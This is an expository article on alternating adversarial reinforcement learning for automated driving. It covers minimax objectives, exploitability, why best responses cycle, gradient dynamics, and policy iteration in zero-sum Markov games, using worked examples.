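# Non-stationarity, cycling and forgetting when driving policies and adversarial traffic train in alternation

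## How a driving policy and adversarial traffic are trained in turns

A driving policy is the learned controller of an automated car. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes at each moment (its own speed, the positions of nearby vehicles, sometimes camera images) to an action such as steering or braking. In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. It drives in a simulator, a reward function scores every time step, and an optimiser shifts the network's parameters towards the actions that led to higher scores. The quantity the optimiser pushes up is the expected return, J, which is the average over many drives of

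r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A typical driving reward increases with speed or progress along the route and includes a penalty for a crash.

Ordinary traffic, whether recorded or simulated, contains few emergencies. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that a policy can therefore keep a high average return even when each crash carries a large penalty. One remedy is to add an adversary, which is a second learned policy or a trajectory generator that controls one or more of the other vehicles and earns reward when the driving policy does badly. In alternating training, one side learns while the other is held fixed, and then they swap. Papers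 on the subject also call the driving policy the ego, the defender or the protagonist.

### The objective

Write π for the driving policy, ν for the adversary, and J(π, ν) for the driving policy's expected return when the two share a road. Adversarial training then aims at

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ].

The inner minimum selects the adversary that most lowers a given driving policy's return. The outer maximum selects the driving policy with the highest worst-case return. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) states the objective for driving in this form, with the minimum taken over a set of feasible adversarial environments. The restriction to feasible environments is important, as explained below.

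If the adversary's return is exactly −J, the two sides are playing a zero-sum Markov game, a multi-step decision problem in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Freezing one player leaves the other with an ordinary single-player learning problem, whose optimal policy is the best response to the frozen player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the driving policy the same return, the value v*, which is the highest return any driving policy can guarantee.

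Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability of π = v* − min over ν of J(π, ν).

This is the per-player definition in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), rewritten for a driver and an adversary. If v* is 100 and the worst allowed adversary reduces a policy's return to 70, the policy's exploitability is 30. Nobody can compute the minimum return exactly in a realistic driving simulator, so the usual approach, described in *Approximate exploitability* (2020), is to freeze the policy and train an opponent against it by standard reinforcement learning. This estimate can be too low but not too high. If the trained opponent only reduces the return to 80, the measured exploitability is 20 instead of 30. The value v* is usually unknown too, but it cancels when comparing the exploitability of two driving policies.

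### The alternating loop

The standard training loop is RARL, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Its learners were simulated pendulums, hoppers and walking robots, and its adversary applied destabilising forces to their bodies.

1. Both policies start from random parameters.
2. The adversary's parameters stay fixed while the protagonist receives a set number of updates. For each update the simulator runs a batch of episodes with both policies acting, and the optimiser adjusts the protagonist from its own observations, actions and rewards.
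3. The protagonist's new parameters stay fixed while the adversary receives its own set number of updates, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. After a preset number of rounds the procedure returns the latest parameters of both policies.

The number of updates per round matters a good deal. With many, each side comes close to a best response before the other moves; with few, it only takes a step in that direction. Ma and colleagues, who carried RARL over to vehicle control, gave each side five updates per round for 4,000 rounds, and started from a driver that had already trained for 5,000 iterations without an adversary. (Their adversary disturbed the car's own steering and acceleration, on a road with no other vehicles, so it was not yet adversarial traffic.)

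Pinto and colleagues describe the loop as running until convergence (step 4), but their printed algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds and has no test for convergence. It returns only the last pair of policies. Training never reuses checkpoints, which are saved copies of earlier policies, and nothing in the loop tests whether the final protagonist can still handle the adversary from fifty rounds earlier.

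Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) uses an adversary that learns, because a protagonist facing a fixed one could overfit to its behaviour. With 50 policies trained per task from different random starts, RARL reached a higher mean reward on four locomotion tasks than the same optimiser without an adversary, even when no adversary was present at test time.

### Three schedules in driving

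Driving researchers have used this idea with very different amounts of alternation. At minimum, they train the driver, train an adversary against it, and then retrain the driver once. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) did this on a simulated four-lane highway. The driver used the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles to choose among five actions (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, do nothing).

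In the first step, the driver learned among rule-based cars that followed the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets acceleration from speed and the gap ahead. Its reward was −1 for a collision, +0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed, and +0.3 for keeping to the right lane. In the second step, the researchers trained an adversary against the finished driver. The adversary received +1 if only the driver crashed, +0.5 if both crashed, and −1 if only the adversary crashed. In the third step, they trained a driver among the adversaries from step two and called it Robust-PPO, after the learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation).

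The first driver's reward fell when adversaries were added. Over 100 test runs on a three-lane highway with adversarial traffic, the new driver, Robust-PPO, earned a higher average reward and lasted longer than the first. This shows a real gain against the adversaries it trained with, but gives little evidence about its exploitability, because the adversary was never retrained against it.

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) used the same one-pass plan to train two cars that drive from camera input at a T-junction in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The baseline drivers trained for about 301,000 steps, the adversary for 58,000 and the retrained drivers for 134,000.

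Repeated alternation runs the RARL loop for many rounds. A recent driving example is ADV-0, the method of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026). The adversary can also adapt by selection, without being a network that learns by reinforcement. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and reweights another vehicle's possible trajectories towards riskier outcomes for the current driver, such as a sudden cut-in. It then trains the driver on the result and starts again.

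With simultaneous updates, both sides learn at the same time. *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021), for example, trains a following car and the lead vehicle together on a shared loss. "Simultaneous" has a different meaning in game theory, where a simultaneous game is one in which neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. Several papers call RARL a simultaneous game in that sense, although its updates alternate.

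### Fixing who moves first

A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits first, and a follower, who responds. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that this fits robust training better than a simultaneous game, because developers settle on a policy before it is tested in the world. In the textbook zero-sum game, the order of play doesn't change the value. With neural networks it can, because J is generally not convex-concave in the parameters, so its max-min and min-max may differ.

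The change to the training rule is small on paper. Let θ be the driver's parameters, ψ the adversary's, and ψ*(θ) the adversary's best response. RARL moves θ along ∂J/∂θ, as if the adversary would stay put. The Stackelberg leader uses the total derivative:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) · ∂J/∂ψ.

The extra term accounts for how the adversary's response will change when the driver changes. In a smooth zero-sum game with the adversary exactly at its best response, the term is zero because ∂J/∂ψ vanishes at a minimum. The term matters when the adversary has not finished learning or has a reward other than −J, both of which are common in driving. Computing it requires a matrix of second derivatives, whose complexity Huang and colleagues give as the square of the number of policy parameters.

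*Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule to highway traffic, with the driving policy as leader and the surrounding vehicles as followers. Scenes started from recorded German highway data and continued in the traffic simulator SUMO. All drivers trained in ordinary traffic before any adversary began to learn. The table gives collision rates in scenes with six vehicles, averaged over three random seeds.

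| Training method | Driver crashes in ordinary simulated traffic | Driver crashes against its own adversary | Adversarial vehicles crash into each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 12.4% | – | – |
| RARL | 57.0% | 6.45% | 93.6% |
| Plain alternation | 61.5% | 4.87% | 95.1% |
| Stackelberg, traffic as leader | 80.3% | 24.9% | 71.2% |
| Stackelberg Driver Model | 15.7% | 13.4% | 68.6% |

The middle column can't be used to rank the drivers, because each one faces a different opponent. RARL and plain alternation look safest there because their adversarial vehicles nearly always hit one another before reaching the driver. In ordinary traffic, the same two drivers crash in more than half of all scenes, far more often than a driver that never met an adversary. The Stackelberg driver avoids most of these extra crashes and does much better than the other game-based methods, but it does not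 quite match the driver trained without an adversary.

Niu and colleagues also varied how often each side updates. In scenes with one adversarial vehicle, the driver's crash rate against the adversary it trained with fell from about 50% at equal update rates to 6.73% with five driver updates per adversary update. Part of that drop reflects a weaker adversary. Against a fixed, pretrained driver, the adversary from the five-to-one run caused crashes in only 19.9% of scenes, compared with 54.0% for the adversary from the equal-rate run.

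### Why the adversary needs limits

An adversary with complete freedom can swerve into the car from half a metre away. Whatever the driver does, it crashes and collects the same penalty. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, spell out the consequence: when no action changes the return, the gradient carries no useful information, and the policy tends to collapse into excessive caution. They call a scenario solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely, or in symbols, if

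max over π′ of J(π′, scenario) ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum safety score. Since nobody can search every possible policy, they use a rule-based expert driver to help steer the scenario generator towards dangerous scenes with a way out. The condition applies to one scene at a time, so it does not promise that a single policy can handle them all.

Sharif and Marijan's experiment had no such condition. They trained one adversary with a reward for collisions and another with a reward only for progress and for driving off the road. Retraining against the second cut the two drivers' rates of collision with other cars from 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.08 and 0.07. Retraining against the first raised the rates from 0.19 and 0.10 to 0.26 and 0.39, although the drivers left the road less often. Sharif and Marijan attribute the increase to deliberate crashes by the adversary, from which the drivers could seldom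 recover. The experiment covered only one junction and two drivers, but the direction of the result fits Mei and colleagues' argument.

Researchers limit the adversary in various ways. Kuutti and colleagues cap the lead vehicle's braking at 6 m/s² so that the car behind can always avoid hitting it. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) makes only a few nearby vehicles adversarial and leaves the rest to drive normally. Huang and colleagues instead change the adversary's reward, adding a term for the best return that a separately trained driver can achieve in the same environment, so that the adversary isn't rewarded for creating impossible situations. These limits become part of the definition of robustness, because exploitability is measured only against the opponents that the designer allows.

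Many of these devices also break the zero-sum assumption, which doesn't fit driving closely because a car has to reach its destination as well as avoid crashing. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the adversary tampers with the car's observations rather than the traffic. The driver's reward is its speed as a fraction of a reference maximum, minus 1 for a safety failure. The adversary is rewarded only for the failure, with 1, so the two rewards sum to the speed term instead of zero. The paper warns that a strict zero-sum reward draws the adversary towards disturbances that slow the car down without endangering it. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) raises a different concern, that surrounding vehicles may simply learn to rush at the car and crash. *VCAT* (2024) also relaxes the assumption, citing the complexity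 of traffic interactions.

ADV-0 instead gives the adversary exactly the negative of the driver's return, on the grounds that an adversary rewarded only for collisions will miss failures such as leaving the road. Both arguments have some merit. Once the adversary's reward differs from −J, however, its best response is no longer the worst case for the driver, so a driver that withstands it in a test may still be highly exploitable in the sense defined above.

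In alternating training, each learner's updates change the environment the other one faces, a problem known as non-stationarity. Training can then fail in two ways. Cycling means that the two sides return to earlier strategies without lasting progress, because each strategy counters the one before. Forgetting means that a policy gets worse against earlier opponents or in ordinary traffic, even though a single policy could have kept that performance.

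## Why best responses can cycle

Alternating training can cycle even if the learner on each side finds an exact best response to its frozen opponent at every turn. If the best response to the opponent's next policy is one the learner has used before, the two sides will repeat the same sequence of policies for as long as training lasts.

Let πₜ and νₜ be the driving policy and the adversary after round t. Training cycles with period k if, from some round onwards, πₜ₊ₖ behaves like πₜ and νₜ₊ₖ behaves like νₜ. The driver's worst-case return then repeats every k rounds. The problem is older than deep learning. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists such cycles among the traditional difficulties of co-evolution, a branch of evolutionary computing in which competing populations evolve side by side.

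### A loop in four steps

In a simple example, a driver follows another car on a motorway and keeps either a long or a short gap. The adversary either brakes hard in front or cuts in from the next lane. A long gap leaves room to stop but also room for a cut-in, while a short gap leaves little room for either. The table gives the driver's chance of finishing safely, using numbers invented for illustration.

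| | Adversary brakes hard | Adversary cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps a long gap | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Driver keeps a short gap | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Start with a long gap and a braking adversary, and let the adversary move first.

1. The adversary switches to cutting in, and the chance of a safe finish falls from 0.9 to 0.3.
2. The driver trains against cut-ins and closes the gap. The chance rises to 0.8.
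3. The adversary trains against the short gap and goes back to hard braking. The chance falls to 0.1.
4. The driver trains against braking and opens the gap again. The chance is 0.9, and both sides are where they began.

Each of these updates is an improvement against the current opponent. A developer who tests the driver only at the end of its own turn will see 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and so on, which looks healthy even though the worst case never rises above 0.3.

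A driver that chooses its gap at random can do better. Let p be the probability of a long gap. The chance of a safe finish is then

- against hard braking: 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p
- against cut-ins: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

The adversary picks whichever is lower, so the driver does best where the two are equal. That gives 1.3p = 0.7, so p = 7/13 and the value is about 0.531. Let q be the adversary's probability of braking. The same reasoning gives 0.3 + 0.6q = 0.8 − 0.7q, so q = 5/13. These two mixtures are the Nash equilibrium. A fixed long gap guarantees only 0.3 and a fixed short gap only 0.1, so their exploitabilities are about 0.231 and 0.431.

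The loop arises because the table has no saddle point in unrandomised policies. A saddle point is a cell that is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, so neither side gains by leaving it. Here 0.9 and 0.8 are the highest in their columns, but neither is the lowest in its row. Exact best responses can't settle in any finite table without a saddle point, because a pair that stopped changing would be a saddle point. If a fixed rule breaks ties, the two sides must eventually return to a pair they have already visited, and from there they repeat. Changing a single number can end the loop. If the long gap scored 0.85 against cut-ins instead of 0.3, it would be the best answer to both attacks and the driver would stay with it.

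In larger tables, training can miss a saddle point because a policy that does fairly well against every opponent is rarely the best response to a particular one. Suppose the driver has a third option, moving to an emptier lane, with a 0.55 chance of a safe finish against either attack. This option has a better worst case than any mixture of the two gaps, but best-response training never selects it because the long gap scores 0.9 against braking and the short gap 0.8 against cut-ins. If the adversary also has a third manoeuvre that holds the driver to 0.55 whichever option it picks, the emptier lane and that manoeuvre form a saddle point, but the four-step loop continues without reaching it.

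### Why small steps do not help

Neural networks don't jump to a best response. They take small gradient steps, and one might expect small steps to drift towards the equilibrium. The gap game shows why they don't. Measure each side's distance from its equilibrium mixture, with x = p − 7/13 for the driver and y = q − 5/13 for the adversary. The chance of a safe finish becomes

J = 0.531 + 1.3xy.

Apart from the constant and the scale, this is f(x, y) = xy, the simplest game on which gradient methods fail. The driver moves x to raise f, the adversary moves y to lower it, and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The slope of f in the x direction is y, and its slope in the y direction is x. If both sides update at once with step size η, the rule is

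x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a percent, per step, and after 500 steps it is 12 times what it was. Each step is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the equilibrium, so it leaves the circle along a tangent and lands outside. A smaller step slows the spiral but does not turn it inwards. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, recount a proof that a family of simultaneous learning rules also moves away from the equilibrium, even when step sizes shrink over time. In the gap game, the spiral has to stop growing when a probability reaches 0 or 1.

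With alternating updates, the adversary responds to the driver's new x instead of the old one. Bailey and colleagues proved that a certain quantity then stays exactly constant. For f = xy and equal step sizes it is

x² + y² + ηxy.

The points that share one value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium. Starting at distance 1 with η = 0.1, the pair stays between about 0.976 and 1.026 from the equilibrium and completes a lap about every 63 steps. Taking turns, as RARL does, therefore stops the pair from spiralling outward, but the pair still cycles without reaching the equilibrium.

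### Averages, and steps that look ahead

The orbit has one useful property, which is that its centre is the equilibrium. The driver's rule says that x changes by ηy at each step. Adding up T steps and dividing by ηT gives

average of y = (x_T − x₀) / (ηT).

Since x stays on a bounded orbit, the numerator can't grow, and the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the example, the average is at most about 0.04 after 500 steps, while the current point is still roughly 1 away from the equilibrium. The same argument holds for x. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves the 1/T rate for games whose strategies are probabilities, if the equilibrium gives every option a positive probability and the step size is small. The gap game meets the equilibrium condition. The known rate for simultaneous steps is slower,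 at 1/√T.

Averaging driving policies has to mean averaging their behaviour, which a developer could do by saving a checkpoint in every round and drawing one at random for each drive. Averaging the weights of two networks may give a policy that behaves like neither. In the four-step loop, drawing equally from the two drivers gives a safe finish with probability 0.5 against braking and 0.55 against cut-ins. The guaranteed probability is therefore 0.5, far better than the latest driver's 0.3 or 0.1. It is still below 0.531 because each side responded only to the other's latest policy. In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of its past opponents instead. RARL keeps only its latest pair, so it gets no benefit from averaging.

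Other methods make the last pair itself converge. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the starting point. On f = xy this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. After 500 steps the distance has shrunk by a factor of about twelve, almost exactly the factor by which plain simultaneous steps increase it. Optimistic gradient steps have a similar effect but use the previous gradient instead of a trial step. They replace the slope y with 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁, a forecast of the opponent's next position. Bailey and colleagues compare both kinds of step to a chord, which passes inside the circle, rather than a tangent, which leaves it.

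*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) summarises the proofs that both methods reach the equilibrium of a zero-sum game in their last iterate. Convergence can be slow, though. For extragradient, *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives a last-iterate rate of 1/√T, against 1/T for the average. Even small games can be hard. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites limits on how fast a related rule, optimistic multiplicative weights, can converge, and these are proved using a game with only two options per side, the same size as the gap example. In driving, extragradient also needs more simulation, because every update requires a second batch of drives. The proofs also assume a convex-concave payoff such as xy, which neural network training generally lacks.

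### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Most games mix skill with matching. Some policies are simply better than others, and some do well only against particular opponents. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made this distinction exact. Write φ(v, w) for the score of agent v against agent w, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A game is transitive if a single rating f explains every result:

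φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is cyclic if every agent's average score over all opponents is zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this form is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a transitive game, training against the latest opponent works because a policy that beats it also beats all the weaker ones before it. When the game has a cyclic part, a policy that beats the latest opponent may still lose to an earlier one.

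Their theorem requires both players to have the same role, and they exclude generative adversarial networks for that reason. A driver and an adversary have different roles as well. One can get round this by letting each contestant bring both a driver and an adversary, playing twice with the roles swapped, and subtracting the scores. The theorem then applies, and its two parts can be read off the original table. In the gap game each score is the sum of four terms:

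- the overall average, 0.525
- a driver term, +0.075 for the long gap and −0.075 for the short one
- an adversary term, −0.025 for braking and +0.025 for cutting in
- a match term, +0.325 when the gap suits the attack and −0.325 when it doesn't

The driver and adversary terms are the transitive part, and the match term is the cyclic part. In a two-by-two table, best responses cycle exactly when the match term is larger than each of the other two. Here it is more than four times the larger of those two, so best responses cycle.

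Whether the transitive or the cyclic part dominates also depends on which policies are in the table. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) studies the disc game, a simple building block in which each player is a point in the plane and the score depends on a cross product of the two points. It shows that, apart from borderline cases, the same scoring rule gives a fully cyclic game if the players' points surround the origin and a fully transitive one if they don't. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. A short training run can mislead in the same way, because the first half of a loop can look like steady improvement.

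Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, describe a game's strategies as forming a spinning top, where height is transitive skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the equilibrium. They found this shape in payoff tables from nine real games. They also proved that cycles can be extremely long. If each player can pass n bits of information to the other through its moves before the result is decided, the game contains a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies. They put the length for Go at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. Go has an optimal strategy that needs no randomness, so it is another game with both a saddle point and cycles that do not pass through it.

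If driving had the same structure, cycling would affect half-trained policies most and fade as both sides improved. However, Czarnecki and colleagues tested symmetric games that people play for fun, not driving tasks.

### Drivers that randomise or react

A stochastic driving policy, unlike a fixed gap, can represent the equilibrium mixture of the gap game, but training may not reach it. Against an adversary that always brakes, the best response is a long gap every time, so a full best-response update removes the randomness. Small gradient steps keep the randomness but circle around the equilibrium mixture, as x and y do above. Niu and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a reward bonus for acting randomly. This bonus counteracts the swing to one extreme, and a large enough bonus would stop the cycling, but the driver would then act more randomly than its task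 requires.

How often the policy randomizes also matters. In the equilibrium, the driver draws a gap at random once per drive and keeps it. A policy network usually outputs a mean and a spread instead, and a new steering or speed command is drawn from them at every time step. Unless the policy uses its current gap as a memory of its choice, these draws will largely cancel out and leave it near an intermediate gap.

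Reacting is the stronger remedy. The gap table treats the driver as if it chose before setting off, but a real policy observes the other cars and can change its gap during the drive. Suppose it recognises the attack in time in a share s of drives and then adopts the right gap, and otherwise keeps its default. With a short default, the chance of surviving hard braking rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.8s. With a long default, the chance of surviving a cut-in rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.5s. At s = 0.5 the loop still runs, but the lowest score on it is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Only when s passes 0.875 does it disappear. From then on the adversary does best to cut in whatever the default, and the driver settles on the short one with a guaranteed 0.8. (This too is an illustration, and it assumes that a late switch of gap costs nothing.)

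How much a car can recognise in time depends on what it observes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020), the driver acts every half second and sees the positions and speeds of up to eight cars within 30 metres. It does not observe their accelerations or what governs their behaviour. Traffic involves both hidden information and simultaneous moves, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games with either.

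In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both driving policies and test environments as code. The best controller for the CARLA simulator uses a reactive rule to distinguish a car parked at the kerb from one stopped in the lane, based on how far the obstacle intrudes and how fast it moves relative to the controlled car. It goes around the parked car if the oncoming lane is clear. A driver with one fixed response to obstacles would get one of these two scenes wrong, and an adversary that could choose the scene would exploit that.

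An adversary can react too, however. It can drift towards the lane line as if to cut in, wait for the driver to close up, and then have the car in front brake. The theorem about long cycles in Go suggests that such feints matter, because each extra exchange of signals before the outcome is fixed makes room for more strategies that counter one another. Better observation shrinks the loop between two simple attacks but can't rule out loops among more complex ones. It is also harder to determine under what conditions training loops when there are many successive states.

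### Has anyone measured a cycle in driving?

No driving study appears to have demonstrated such a cycle, though it would be easy to recognise in a cross-play matrix. In the gap game, successive drivers alternate between short and long gaps, so the scores would form a chequerboard. In a purely transitive game, each later driver would score higher against every adversary, and each later adversary would hold every driver to a lower score. Most published experiments are too short, or compare too few checkpoints, to tell these patterns apart.

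The longest run with a useful log is that of Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*. They alternated a driver and its adversarial traffic for 15 rounds on a straight stretch of road in CARLA. The adversary earned reward for approaching and blocking the driver and lost reward for violent impacts. They then ran two tests:

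- Against the original pretrained driver, adversaries from later rounds caused more collisions per second and per 100 metres.
- Against the adversary from round 15, drivers from later rounds had fewer collisions.

These trends are evidence against a fast loop, because both curves would have zigzagged if each side had been switching back and forth every round or two. A slow loop would be harder to detect. On the xy orbit, each side improves against a fixed opponent for half a lap, or about 31 steps at step size 0.1. Yang and colleagues report only one row and one column of a 15-by-15 matrix, so their results would look the same if the driver had improved against the last adversary while getting worse against the fifth.

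Niu and colleagues came closer to a full matrix by testing drivers saved at five points, from the end of pretraining at 20,000 steps to 55,000 steps, against adversaries with several levels of training, in scenes with six vehicles. For any given driver, adversaries with more training caused more crashes, and they conclude that the driver also improved steadily. This pattern is again transitive, but it comes from a method designed to be more stable than plain alternation. They published no such matrix for RARL or for plain alternation, where a cycle would be more likely.

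Bouton and colleagues trained five successive levels of driver for merging into dense traffic. Odd levels learned to merge and even levels learned to keep their lane. They note that this procedure may not converge, but that if it does, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Their cross-play table, with 500 simulations per cell, shows no sign of a cycle. All three merging policies succeeded more than 90% of the time in every environment, and level 5 was hardly better than level 3. But the experiment was unlikely to produce a cycle, because each level trained against a mixture of all lower levels, which discourages cycling, and the lane-keeping cars received no reward for making a merge fail.

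*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) describes a purer version, in which each level trains only against the one below, but it stops at level 3. In the gap game, a driver that starts with the long gap at level 0 returns to it at level 4. The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues stops even earlier, after training one adversary and retraining one driver.

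The results for ADV-0 allow a more direct test of the game's structure. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports the average reward of two drivers against two adversaries. One driver and one adversary come from training in which the adversary keeps learning, and the other two come from training in which the adversary only picks the worst of a fixed generator's trajectories. The rewards are averaged over six learning algorithms with five random seeds each.

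| | Adversary from a fixed generator | Adversary that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Driver trained with a fixed generator | 41.03 | 39.01 |
| Driver trained with a learning adversary | 44.60 | 43.47 |

The bottom-right cell is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, so this table has a saddle point. Splitting the table the same way as the gap table gives a driver term of about 2.0, an adversary term of 0.8 and a match term of only 0.2, which is well within the spread between seeds. These four policies therefore show almost no tendency to cycle. However, they are the final policies from separate training methods, not successive checkpoints from one run.

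One part of the loop has experimental support. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) repeatedly trained adversaries against the same driver, which had learned by imitation. Each adversary tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, and that way differed considerably between runs. Such adversaries are more like the gap game's all-braking or all-cutting-in adversary than its equilibrium mixture. The paper did not test the rest of the loop, which would mean retraining the driver against one such attack and checking whether another that it used to survive now succeeds.

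Unstable training curves can't fill the gap, because the unsolvable scenes that Mei and colleagues warn about can produce them without any cycle.

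## When alternating updates converge and when they loop

In the gap game, each side makes one decision. In a real drive, both sides decide many times, and each pair of decisions changes the situation they face next. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that such a zero-sum Markov game still has an equilibrium if it has finitely many states and actions and discounts future rewards.

His method keeps a table v with one number per state, an estimate of the driver's return from that state onwards. At each state s the two sides face a small payoff table like the one for the gaps. The entry for driver action a and adversary action b is

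r(s, a, b) + γ · (average of v over the possible next states).

Solving this payoff table, with randomisation where necessary, gives a new estimate for s. Let T be the operation that does this at every state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d at any state, they differ by at most γd after T is applied, so T is a γ-contraction. Applying T repeatedly therefore brings any starting estimates to the same fixed point v*, which holds the true value of every state. This procedure, value iteration, always converges but can be slow. Policy iteration is meant to be faster and works by calculating the long-run return of whole policies, but its best-known version that needs less computation can loop.

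### Solving the opponent's whole problem

Hoffman and Karp published a convergent form of policy iteration in 1966. Each round has two steps.

1. Evaluation: freeze the driver's policy π and solve the adversary's entire multi-step problem against it. The result is π's worst-case return from every state, written Jπ.
2. Improvement: put Jπ into the payoff tables, solve the table at each state, and give the driver the resulting (possibly randomised) actions as its new policy π′.

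The driver's worst case never gets worse from one round to the next. Keeping π in the improvement step would guarantee exactly Jπ, so playing the new policy π′ for one step and then returning to π guarantees at least Jπ. Repeating the argument for more steps shows that Jπ′ is at least Jπ at every state. When the players move in turn and see each other's moves, the method never returns to an earlier policy and stops after finitely many rounds, a known result restated in *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games with bounded first return times is strongly polynomial* (2013).

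The guarantee requires a lot of computation because every round contains a full single-player optimisation for the adversary. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) cites a proof that the number of these optimisations grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

### Evaluating against a fixed opponent

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed an evaluation step that takes less computation. Their method freezes both policies and computes the pair's return, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. It then solves the payoff tables as before to give both sides new policies. Van der Wal showed in *Discounted Markov games* (1978) that this method can loop forever. According to *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (Bertsekas, 2021), Van der Wal's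 example has a single state besides the end of the game.

A game of the same size, with invented numbers and γ = 0.9, shows how the loop arises. A driver approaches a motorway exit beside an adversary. The driver can press on or hang back, and the adversary can let it through or force it off at the exit.

| | Adversary lets it through | Adversary forces it off |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses on | 1 point, then the same situation again | 5 points, and the drive ends |
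| Driver hangs back | 0 points, then the same situation again | 0 points, then the same situation again |

The true value is 5. A driver that always presses on would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if the adversary kept letting it through, so the adversary does better to force it off. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method misses this answer when it starts from v = 0:

1. With v = 0, pressing on earns 1 or 5 and hanging back earns 0. The driver presses on and the adversary lets it through. The return of this pair, if neither ever changes, is 10.
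2. With v = 10, pressing on earns 1 + 9 = 10 or 5, while hanging back earns 0 + 9 = 9 for certain. The driver hangs back and the adversary tries to force it off. The return of this pair is 0.
3. With v = 0, the method is back at the start.

In the second round, the driver waits for an outcome that can occur only if the adversary never changes its policy. Hoffman and Karp's method avoids this mistake because it evaluates pressing on against the adversary's best response, which gives 5. The driver then presses on in every later round.

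This loop has a different cause from the loop in the gap game. The payoff table has a saddle point in unrandomised actions in both rounds, and the method finds it, but the estimate of future value is wrong. Bertsekas explains the loop using Newton's method, which replaces a curve with a straight line at the current point and jumps to where that line meets the target. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method does this for the equation v = Tv. With one decision-maker, T bends in only one direction and the jumps converge, but with a maximiser and a minimiser it can bend both ways. In the exit game, T rises steeply, stays flat at 5 for v between about 4.4 and 5.6, then rises steeply again. A jump from either steep part overshoots the flat middle.

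### Repairs, and a repair that failed

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to prevent the overshooting by shortening the Newton step. Their algorithm measures the error of v by the squared length of Tv − v and tries smaller and smaller fractions of the step until the error falls enough. They published a proof that the algorithm converges, but *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states and γ = 0.6.

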